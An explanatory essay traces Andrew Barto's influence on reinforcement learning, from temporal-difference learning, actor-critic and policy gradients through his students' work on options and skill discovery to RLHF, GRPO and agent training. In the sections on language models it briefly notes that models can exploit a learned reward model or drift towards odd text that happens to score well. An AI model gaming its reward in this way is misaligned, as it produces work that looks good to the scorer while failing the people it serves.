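# Andrew Barto's influence through his students, and reinforcement learning's role in modern AI

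## The methods Barto and Sutton built, 1977–1999

Andrew Barto is a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he began as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977 and retired in 2012. With Richard Sutton, his first doctoral student, he developed much of modern reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave them the 2024 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing.

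ACM (2025) honoured Barto and Sutton for the concepts and algorithms on which reinforcement learning rests. It connects their work to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and to ChatGPT. Other people did part of the work between Barto and Sutton's laboratory research of the late 1970s and these systems. Some were Barto's students, while others never worked for him. UMass Amherst's *Positive Reinforcement* (2025) reports that he took on 27 doctoral candidates. How much of today's practice descends from Barto therefore depends first on what he and Sutton created themselves and what they adopted from others or shared with them.

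### Learning from reward

Suppose a program, called the agent, has to choose insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. Philip Thomas, one of Barto's later students, studies this problem at Amherst. At each step the agent observes a state (recent glucose readings, say), takes an action (a dose) and receives a reward, a number that is high when glucose stays near its target and low when it strays. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick a dose in each state.

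A good dose now may bring its benefit hours later, so the agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. A value function, written V(s), estimates the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy.

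Mathematicians already had a framework for such problems, the Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and yields a reward. The standard theory assumed the decision-maker knew all the probabilities and rewards beforehand. In RL the agent may know none of them and has to find out by acting.

This separates RL from supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, in which people supply the right answer for every training example. A program that learns to read handwriting, for instance, trains on thousands of letters labelled "A" or "B". No one can label the insulin doses this way. The reward measures how well things went but doesn't show what would have gone better. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a memoir of forty years in the field, compares the source of reward to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing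 how to improve it. The critic need not even know what the agent did, since it can judge the consequences alone. The agent therefore has to generate alternatives and try them out, and it learns more slowly than a program that gets the answers.

The idea of machines that learn from reward predates Barto's work. Alan Turing sketched a machine with pleasure and pain signals in 1948, and in 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated a network that learned from reward. Research on the idea then declined, which Barto attributes to researchers moving to supervised learning while believing they were still studying trial and error. Farley and Clark's next paper was about classifying patterns. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who built an influential early neural network in 1960, described its training as trial and error, although it learned by correcting errors against known answers. Meanwhile, most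 AI researchers turned from learning to programs that manipulate symbols, and regarded trial and error as a weak, general-purpose method.

When Barto arrived at Amherst, "it was extremely unfashionable to do what we were doing," he told the news site Axios, in a remark UMass Amherst reprints. He came to work on a project that the US Air Force funded from September 1977 to August 1980. Sutton, who had studied psychology at Stanford, joined in 1978. The project existed because A. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, had an odd hypothesis that each neuron is a small hedonist, which adjusts its connections to get more of a local kind of pleasure and less of a local kind of pain. In their report to the Air Force, Barto and Sutton (1981) wrote that they aimed to find out whether such goal-seeking elements could serve as components of intelligent machines. They searched the history of AI and animal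 psychology to see whether Klopf's idea was new and worth pursuing. They concluded that the field had mostly neglected genuine trial-and-error learning and that they should continue.

### Credit over time

Barto and Sutton faced what Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had in 1961 called the credit assignment problem. If a player makes forty moves and loses, for example, the problem is to work out which moves were to blame. *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1984), Sutton's doctoral thesis, was about this problem, and all the methods that came out of the Amherst work are ways of solving it.

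Sutton's own answer was temporal-difference (TD) learning. The obvious way to learn a value function is to wait until the end, see what the return was, and correct every earlier estimate towards it. A TD learner waits only one step. It moves from state s to the next state s′, collects the reward r, and compares its old estimate with the better-informed one that it can now make. The gap is the TD error, δ (delta):

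δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the agent values its present state at 0.5. It acts, receives no reward, and lands in a state it values at 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate for the first state is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so δ = 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. The positive δ means the first state looks better than the agent had estimated. The agent then moves its old estimate a small part of the way toward the new one. With a step size of 0.1, V(s) rises from 0.5 to 0.522.

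The agent can learn before any reward arrives by using one guess to correct another, which specialists call bootstrapping. Real rewards keep this from being circular. Take three states in a row, A, B and C, all valued at zero, with a reward of 1 on leaving C. After the first pass, only C's value has changed, to 0.1. On the second pass, B rises to 0.009 because it leads to C, which now has some value. On the third pass, A begins to rise. The reward's effect spreads backwards one state per pass, until the values of the early states predict it too. Because this plain version is slow, Barto and Sutton added eligibility traces, fading records of recently visited states that let one TD error correct several of them at once.

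In the 1988 paper that made the method widely known, Sutton used the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional learner stores the week's predictions and corrects them all on Saturday, while a TD learner corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday, which spreads out the computing and saves memory. Sutton argued that the TD method also makes better use of experience, converging faster and predicting more accurately.

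In the same paper, Sutton named Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, as the earliest and best-known use of a TD method. The program scored board positions and adjusted each score towards the score of a later position. According to Barto, the Amherst group did not fully see the connection at first, and was surprised to find that Sutton had improved on a central part of such a famous program. Sutton extended the technique beyond checkers into a general way of learning predictions, which other people could analyse and apply to other problems.

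Barto was even more surprised by a second connection, to dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman had developed in the 1950s. Dynamic programming solves a problem of many stages by working back from the last stage, saving each result for use in the stage before. A learner can get the same effect by making many forward passes and backing up its predictions at every step, although dynamic programming had seemed useless for learning because experience runs forwards. As far as Barto could discover, Samuel and Bellman never cited each other. The link gave RL a mathematical foundation in control theory, and Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) made the case to control engineers at the American Control Conference. Their example was Q-learning, a method Chris Watkins had devised in Cambridge, England, for learning the value of each action in each state.

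Backgammon made the practical gain clear. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM, who was not a student of Barto's, combined TD learning with a neural network in TD-Gammon, a program that taught itself to play near the level of the strongest grandmasters. Tesauro's representation of backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. Barto reports a rough calculation that conventional dynamic programming would have needed more than 1,000 years for a single sweep through them on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon avoided such sweeps by learning only from positions that came up in play, though it still needed more than a million games against itself. RL was rightly considered slow compared with supervised learning, but supervised learning could not have solved this problem without an expert to label the moves.

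### The actor, the critic and the pole

A value function only makes predictions, but an agent must also choose actions. Before Sutton had finished his thesis, he, Barto and Charles Anderson, Barto's second graduate student, wrote a paper describing a design that does both. They tested it on a problem that Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had tackled in 1968 with their program BOXES. A pole is hinged to a cart that runs on a short straight track. At regular intervals the controller reads four quantities (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and its rate of turn) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. A trial ends when the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. The controller has no model of the physics, and its only feedback on its performance is a signal that the trial has failed.

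BOXES divided the possible readings into a finite number of cells. Each cell held one instruction, left or right, and a clock that measured how long the system ran before failing after using it. After a failure, the program tried the opposite instruction in the cells it had visited and kept whichever had delayed failure longer. This worked, but the program learned only when it failed, so it learned less often as it improved.

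Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, split the work between two simple units. One, now called the actor, held a weight for each cell and pushed left or right according to that weight plus random noise, so it sometimes tried the other direction. The second, the critic, learned by TD to predict failure from each cell. The external signal was −1 at failure and 0 otherwise. The actor learned from the critic's TD error rather than directly from that signal.

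For example, if the critic rates the current cell at −0.6, meaning that failure is likely soon, and a push to the left takes the cart into a cell rated −0.3, then with γ = 0.95 the TD error is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.3) + 0.6 = 0.315. The actor immediately becomes more likely to push left in that cell, even though the pole has not fallen and no outside signal has arrived. The same error also corrects the critic's prediction. Both units kept traces of recent activity, so pushes from the last few moments received some of the credit, and both kept their weights from one trial to the next.

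Demetrios Politis and William Licata, two engineers in Michigan who wanted to use the controller in radar, programmed it themselves in the same year. In *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (1983), they reported that BOXES averaged about 4,000 steps before failure in Barto's simulation after some 100 trials. They stopped a typical run of their own actor-critic on its 28th trial, when that trial had passed 10,000 steps without a fall. Runs with other random seeds gave similar results.

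The two figures are not directly comparable. Politis and Licata had found an error in the Amherst program, and once it was corrected, the pole hit its limits within a single sampling interval, before the controller could learn anything. They got around this by lengthening the pole from 0.25 metres to 10 metres, which made it fall more slowly, though they noted that sampling more often would also have worked. Their runs are good evidence that the learning rule worked for other researchers, but little evidence of how much it outperformed BOXES on the original task.

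Barto and his co-authors used the pole as a stand-in for the problem a neuron faces. They still had Klopf's neurons in mind, and argued that a single unit inside a large network faces a learning problem at least as hard as balancing the pole, because the unit acts, much happens elsewhere, and an evaluation arrives some time later.

### Policy gradients

The actor of 1983 adjusted its policy by a sensible rule of thumb. Ronald Williams, of Northeastern University in Boston, supplied a mathematical justification for rules of this kind. Williams wrote with Barto and Sutton but was not a student of either, and was already known as one of the three authors of the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. In 1992 Williams published a family of algorithms under the name REINFORCE. The policy has adjustable parameters θ (theta) and gives each action a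 a probability π(a|s). After acting and seeing the return G, the agent changes its parameters by

Δθ = α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The step size is α, and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the usual return. Each update makes the chosen action more probable if it did better than the baseline and less probable if it did worse. On average, the updates follow the gradient of expected return.

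A small example shows why the baseline matters. An agent picks A or B with equal probability. A always returns 5 and B always returns 3, and a single parameter raises the probability of A. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, trying A raises the parameter by 0.25 and trying B lowers it by 0.15. Each update favors the action just tried because both returns are positive, but the average update is a rise of 0.05, which correctly favors A. With a baseline of 4, trying either action raises the parameter by 0.05, so the average is the same but the updates no longer vary. A baseline that does not depend on the action never changes the average update, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 whatever the parameters are.

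REINFORCE in its basic form waits for the full return, which can vary wildly from one attempt to the next. A learned value function could steady it, but there was a difficulty. A change of policy also changes which states the agent will visit, and the agent cannot easily tell how. In 1999 Sutton, by then at AT&T's laboratory in New Jersey, published the policy gradient theorem with David McAllester, Satinder Singh (another of Barto's former students) and Yishay Mansour. For expected return J it reads

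∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s under its present policy, and q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action a there. The formula has no term for how d(s) changes. An agent can therefore estimate the slope from its ordinary experience, without a model of the world. The four authors also showed that a learned approximation can replace the true q, under certain conditions, and that the procedure still converges to a policy that no small change would improve. This put a version of the actor-critic on firm ground sixteen years after the pole.

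In the second edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish actor-critic methods from methods that use a value function only as a baseline, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*. An actor-critic's value function must bootstrap, as Sutton's critic did, which introduces some bias and makes the result depend on the quality of the approximation. The distinction matters for tracing the descent of language-model training methods, which include both kinds. ACM lists policy gradients among the approaches that Barto and Sutton developed "jointly and with others". Others did a good deal of this work, since Williams developed the basic update and its baseline, and Barto was not one of the four authors of the policy gradient theorem.

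### The textbook

Most people in the field came to know Barto's name through *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which he and Sutton published in 1998. The book presented dynamic programming, learning from complete trials and TD learning in one notation, as variations on a single problem. It brought together results that had been scattered across psychology, control engineering and AI, so that a student could learn them in a term. ACM says it is still the standard reference and has been cited more than 75,000 times. That count doesn't distinguish what Barto and Sutton discovered from what they explained well. Much of the book's material came from other researchers, including Bellman and Watkins, but thousands of researchers learned the subject in the book's terms.

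The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook added chapters on psychology and neuroscience, partly because of a finding from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory. The laboratory had shown that dopamine neurons in animals fire strongly at a reward only when it is unexpected, and that as the animal learns, the burst moves to the earliest cue that predicts the reward. The temporal-difference (TD) error behaves the same way.

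## Barto's later students and what they added, 1993–2015

Barto went on training doctoral students for some thirty years after Sutton, and much of his influence runs through them. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Andrew Gehret Barto* page lists 24, while the university counts 27 candidates. The database relies on readers to send in names, and at least two are missing: Charles Anderson, who worked with Barto and Sutton on the pole, and Bruno Castro da Silva, who now runs Barto's old laboratory with Philip Thomas. (Michigan Engineering's *Winning the “Nobel Prize” of computing* describes both of the laboratory's directors as Barto's past students.)

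The table gives seven of the students, followed by two whom the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Richard Stuart Sutton* page lists as Sutton's own.

| Name | PhD | Main contribution | Post (year of latest information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | 1984 | Temporal-difference learning; the actor-critic, with Barto and Anderson | Founder, Oak Lab; professor, University of Alberta (2026) |
| Satinder Singh | 1993 | Options; the search for optimal rewards | Professor, University of Michigan (2025) |
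| Balaraman Ravindran | 2004 | Skills that carry over between situations with the same structure | Professor, Indian Institute of Technology Madras (2024) |
| Özgür Şimşek | 2008 | Finding useful skills in a graph of states | University of Bath (2023) |
| George Konidaris | 2011 | Skill chaining; skill learning on robots | Associate professor, Brown University (2025) |
| Scott Niekum | 2013 | Robots that learn tasks from demonstrations | Associate professor, UMass Amherst (2025) |
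| Philip Thomas | 2015 | Learning algorithms that limit the probability of bad behaviour | Associate professor, UMass Amherst (2025) |
| Doina Precup (Sutton's student) | 2000 | Options | McGill University and Google DeepMind (2024) |
| David Silver (Sutton's student) | 2009 | AlphaGo | Co-founder, Ineffable Intelligence (2026) |

Many of Barto's students stayed in universities. UMass Amherst's *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society* (2025) places more than a dozen of them in leading RL programmes around the world. Sutton and Silver now run companies. Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Silver's company is valued at $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods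 behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*).

A genealogy is good evidence of who trained whom, and joint papers are good evidence of who worked together. *A. G. Barto's Publications* lists papers with Şimşek from 2004, Konidaris from 2005, Niekum from 2010 and Thomas from 2011. Neither can establish that an idea would not have arisen elsewhere, and most of the ideas below had precursors outside Amherst. The genealogy can also understate a connection. It puts Precup two steps from Barto, although Precup earned a doctorate at Amherst, where Sutton had returned for three years to work with Barto.

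### Skills as single actions

Plain TD learning is slow when an agent chooses one small step at a time and the goal is far off. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a way for an agent to choose a whole skill, called an option, just as it chooses an ordinary action. People plan in a similar way. In the paper's example, a traveller decides whether to visit another city without first working out the finger movements needed to phone for a taxi.

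An option has three parts. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The termination condition β(s) is the probability that the option stops on reaching state s.

Take a grid of two rooms, each three cells by three, with a wall between them and a single doorway, D:

```
A . .   . . .
. . L D R . .
. . .   . . G
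```

The agent moves one cell at a time and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, G. "Go to the doorway" is an option. Its initiation set is the nine cells of the left room, its policy follows a shortest route from each cell to the doorway, D, and β is 0 inside the room and 1 at D. An ordinary action also counts as an option that always stops after one step.

To learn what an option is worth, the agent makes its TD update when the option ends rather than after every step. If option o starts in state s and ends k steps later in state s′, the agent updates its estimate by

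Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α [r + γᵏ max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

Here r is the discounted reward collected on the way, and the maximum is taken over the options available in s′. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has already learned the value of the doorway D, which is 0.729 because the reward arrives on the fourth step from there. D is across the room from the corner A, four steps away, so a single update sets the estimate for taking the option at A to 0.9⁴ × 0.729 = 0.478, which is the correct value.

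Sutton and his co-authors tested this on a grid of four rooms, where each move had a one-in-three chance of going in the wrong direction. They gave the agent eight options for walking to the hallways, with accurate models of where each option led, and had it plan by sweeping repeatedly through all the cells. After two sweeps with the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value and the agent had a complete optimal plan, whereas planning with single steps left most cells with a value of zero.

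Sutton and his co-authors acknowledged that this was a favourable case, because the goal was itself a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the task. An agent with both options and single steps still planned much faster than one with only single steps, and had nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. However, they also cite work by Hauskrecht and colleagues in which adding options could slow planning.

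In the options paper, which Barto did not co-author, Sutton and colleagues wrote that all of their results had precursors and that their contribution was a simpler and more general setting. They built on the theory of semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions take varying amounts of time. They named Barto's students Steven Bradtke and Michael Duff among those who had brought that theory into RL, along with Sridhar Mahadevan and Ronald Parr, who were not his students.

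### Finding the doorway

The hallway options worked because people had chosen them well. An agent in an unfamiliar place would have to discover which skills are worth having itself. Many researchers had suggested looking for bottlenecks, such as doorways, but they defined bottlenecks in different ways.

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, offered an exact definition. They drew the agent's world as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each possible move, and scored each state v by

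Σ wₛₜ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

The sum runs over all pairs of states s and t other than v. σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. The weight wₛₜ lets some pairs count more than others. With equal weights, the sum is betweenness, an established measure of how central a point is in a network.

In the small grid above, counting each pair once, the doorway D scores 81 because all 9 × 9 journeys between the rooms go through it. L scores slightly more, at 85. It lies on every route from the other eight cells of its room to the ten cells beyond it, which gives 80, and journeys within its room add 5. R also scores 85, by symmetry, while the corner A scores about 1.3. Şimşek and Barto turned each local peak into a subgoal, so here the agent would learn one skill for reaching L and another for reaching R. They found the same pattern in their own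 two-room grid, with the peaks on either side of the doorway.

The definition also works where there are no rooms. In tic-tac-toe, Şimşek and Barto gave weight only to paths that ended in a win. The highest-scoring position let the player set up a fork, a threat to complete two winning lines at once. Several groups had earlier divided the graph into tightly connected clusters and looked for the links between them, but this approach finds doorways and fails in tic-tac-toe. Amy McGovern, another of Barto's students, had worked with him on finding states that are common in successful attempts and rare in failures. Their method needed the agent to have solved the task already, and it missed any doorway that was not on the way to the current goal.

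To check whether the choice of skills mattered, Şimşek and Barto compared three learners. One had only single-step actions, one also had the betweenness skills, and one had the same number of skills with randomly chosen subgoals. Each faced 100 tasks with random goals, in the two-room grid and two other small worlds. The betweenness skills greatly reduced the steps needed. Random skills helped in some cases, but much less, so the gain depended on which skills the learner had.

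Computing betweenness requires a complete map, which an agent in a new place does not have. Şimşek and Barto therefore proposed that the agent draw small maps from short stretches of experience and keep the states that repeatedly appear as peaks of betweenness. This method found suitable subgoals in a six-room grid. It also found them in a grid whose "walls" were only squares with a high penalty, where two of their earlier methods had found almost none.

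### Working backwards from the goal

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it may never be in exactly the same state twice, and counting paths through individual states no longer works. In *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, Konidaris and Barto (2009) started instead from the end of the task.

Suppose the agent in the two-room example has reached G a few times. It creates an option for reaching G and learns a policy for it by ordinary RL. To learn where the option works, it records whether each run succeeds and trains a classifier to separate the states it succeeded from and the states it failed from. The option might be reliable throughout the right room but unreliable from the left. The right room then becomes the target of a second option, which ends when the agent enters it. If the left room were larger, a third option might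 lead into the region where the second one works, and so on back to the start.

Both methods can produce a skill for getting through the doorway, but for different reasons. Betweenness identifies the doorway whatever the goal is, because many paths pass through it. In a chain, a skill ends at the doorway only if the next skill becomes reliable there, and a different goal could produce a different chain.

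Konidaris and Barto tried the method on Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles into a hole. The agent lost 5 points for each push and 1 for each step of coasting, and gained 10,000 for reaching the hole. On average over 100 runs, agents that built chains did significantly better than agents without options by the 50th game. By the 250th, they found consistently good solutions, while the others did much worse and varied more. Agents that received ready-made options from earlier runs did well from the first game, which indicates that the skills themselves caused the improvement. In a second, harder layout, building the chain slightly reduced the agents' performance at first.

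Roboticists already had the idea of arranging controllers so that each one brings the robot to a place where the next can take over. They usually supplied the controllers and their working ranges in advance, whereas skill chaining learns both. Konidaris and Barto later worked with Scott Kuindersma and Roderic Grupen on skill learning on a mobile robot (2011). *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) combined skill chaining with deep neural networks.

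### Where rewards come from

In all this work, someone had chosen the rewards in advance, such as 1 point for reaching G or 10,000 for sinking the ball. RL algorithms run the same way wherever the reward comes from, and the theory offers little guidance on how to choose it. Animal behavior suggests that the choice is not obvious. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and that monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any external reward. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation. Barto, Singh and Lewis credit Jürgen Schmidhuber, who did not come from Barto's laboratory, with first building a form of curiosity into RL agents in the early 1990s.

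Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the question through evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but an animal learns from hunger, thirst and pain, not from a count of its descendants. The authors therefore separated the reward, which the agent learns from, from fitness, which measures how well its life went. They defined the optimal reward function r* for a given agent as

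r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all candidate reward functions r

Here h is the history of one lifetime, in which the agent learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, and F is the fitness of that history. In engineering, F can represent how well the history meets the designer's goals.

Their first experiment put a simple learning agent in a six-by-six grid, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Eating relieved hunger for one time step, and each such step added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The obvious reward function rewards the agent for not being hungry and ignores thirst. Singh and his co-authors compared 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

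Many of the reward functions beat the best one based on fitness alone. The most successful subtracted 0.05 for each step on which the agent was both hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the fitness-based ones had such a penalty. Performance peaked sharply when the two amounts differed by 0.04, and some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agents drank far more often and did not eat enough.

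In the second experiment the food was in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of some 54,000 reward functions made opening a box mildly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point.

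These extra rewards help because the agent is limited. It has one finite life and learns slowly, and a reward for drinking lets it learn much earlier that it is on the right track. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). Their agent hunted for worms in a small maze of corridors and could look only a fixed number of steps ahead. A bonus for actions it had not tried recently helped a great deal at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead would have. The bonus made no difference to an agent that could look eight steps ahead, which was enough to find the worm from anywhere.

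They then hid the worm until the agent was on top of it, and gave the agent no memory of where it had already searched. With the designer's measure as its reward, the agent ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.0060 it would have eaten by moving at random. With the best reward they found, it ate 0.0745 per step. That reward put a weight of 0.989 on trying neglected actions and 0.147 on eating.

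The reward used to train an agent can therefore differ from the measure used to judge it. Using the designer's goal as the reward, though natural, can be a poor choice for a limited agent. Other rewards need careful tuning, since a thirst penalty that was slightly too large or too small lost most of its benefit. The best reward also depends on the agent. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward different from its designer's goal, so a bonus that helps one agent may not help a more capable one.

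Singh and his co-authors could calculate fitness exactly and simulate as many lifetimes as they liked, which most designers cannot do. Someone designing a reward for insulin doses, for example, cannot try thousands of candidates on patients. They would have to search in a simulator, then judge the resulting policy by their original goal, such as the patient's health, rather than by the reward it had learned to maximise.

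## How reinforcement learning came to train language models and agents, 2017–2026

Sutton's student David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players, then improved through policy gradients by playing earlier versions of itself. Its reward was easy to define, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but nobody can write such a rule for what makes a summary good or an answer helpful.

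### Learning the reward from people

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. This is supervised learning, because the text supplies the right answer at every position. The pretrained model writes fluently, but it may continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it to give replies that people prefer. In RL terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for each token are its policy.

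People score replies inconsistently on a numerical scale, but they can usually say which of two is better. Developers therefore have the model write several replies to one prompt and ask raters to compare them. They use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(1), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. During training, a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. In this example, training pushes the scores apart with a weight of 0.27 if the rater picks A, and together with a weight of 0.73 if the rater picks B. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

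The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here y is a reply, π(y) is the probability the model now gives it, and π₀(y) is the probability the model gave it before RL began. The second term penalizes drift from the starting point. Without it, the model could move towards strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of replies that raters saw. β sets how much drift the developers accept. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and score 2 and 1. The best policy gives the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1.

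In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn a behaviour from human comparisons, without a hand-written reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and published the result as InstructGPT in 2022. Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained in much the same way.

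### Rewards a program can check

A reward model copies its raters' judgement imperfectly, and some tasks don't need one. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Matt Riemer, a research engineer at IBM, gave Brodsky the example of mathematics, where a program can check whether the answer is right. Developers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward.

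The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known account of the method in its paper on DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In an experiment called R1-Zero, its researchers took a pretrained model, gave it problems with checkable answers, and told it to write out its reasoning before answering. One rule rewarded correct answers, checked against a known solution or by running the model's program on test cases. Another rewarded answers that followed the required layout. The model saw no worked solutions written by people at this stage. The researchers avoided a learned reward model because they had found that a language model could exploit one during long training.

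On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its replies grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the answer and the layout. Its replies also mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. It later brought back reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check.

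The learning step can be worked out by hand. If the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives a weight of 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update uses these weights to make every token of the right answer more probable and every token of the wrong answers less probable. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.43, which gives final weights of 1.73 and −0.58.

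This is close to Williams's REINFORCE update of 1992, with the group's average as the baseline. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time.

GRPO assigns credit crudely. If a correct solution of 5,000 tokens includes a mistaken step that the model later abandoned, the update reinforces that step as strongly as the one that solved the problem. Training can distinguish the two only by averaging over many attempts.

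### How much of this came from Barto's circle

All of these methods use Barto and Sutton's framework, in which an agent learns a policy from reward. The policy gradients they rely on date back to work by Williams, Sutton and Singh.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, is a policy-gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. Once an update has made an action about 20% more or less probable than it was when the agent tried it, PPO stops rewarding further change in that direction. This keeps one batch of lucky results from ruining the policy.

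PPO normally also has a critic, which descends directly from the work at Amherst. As the language model writes, the critic predicts the final reward from the text so far. PPO grades each token by adding up the TD errors from that token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step, much as Barto and Sutton's eligibility traces fade. With λ below 1, this is an actor-critic in the strict sense of Sutton and Barto's textbook, because one estimate helps to correct another. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the intermediate estimates cancel out, leaving the total reward minus the critic's prediction before that token, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

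The critic plays a smaller role in RLHF than it did in pole balancing, however. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described the task as a bandit problem, in which a single choice is followed by a reward. The model receives a prompt and writes a reply, and nothing outside the model changes while it writes. The reward model then scores the whole reply, and the episode ends.

Several newer methods, including GRPO, have no critic. A critic is typically as large as the model it evaluates, so training one takes a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek's researchers also argued that the result is hard to predict from a partial chain of reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. R1 therefore learned without TD learning, the idea most closely associated with Sutton. Some preference training does not use RL. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford rearranged the RLHF objective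 so that developers could train a model directly on the human comparisons, without a reward model or trial and error.

The RL stage of training depends on pretraining, which draws on no particular work from Barto's laboratory. RL can reinforce a good answer only after the agent has produced one. If a model chose at random among 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular ten-token answer would be 1 in 10⁵⁰, so it would almost certainly never receive a reward to learn from. R1-Zero started from a model that already solved 15.6% of the competition problems. Riemer made a similar point to Brodsky, that RL agents had lacked enough understanding of the world to explore sensibly and that language models can supply it. The connection ACM drew between Barto and Sutton's work and ChatGPT is therefore sound for the RL stage, but most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

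### Delayed reward returns with agents

The same training works for models that use tools. When OpenAI released its programming agent Codex in May 2025, it said it had used RL on real coding tasks to train the agent to run a project's tests repeatedly until they passed. Such an agent reads some files, changes one, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Its actions change what it sees next, and the reward may come after dozens of steps, so the task is much closer to balancing the pole on its cart than to writing a single reply.

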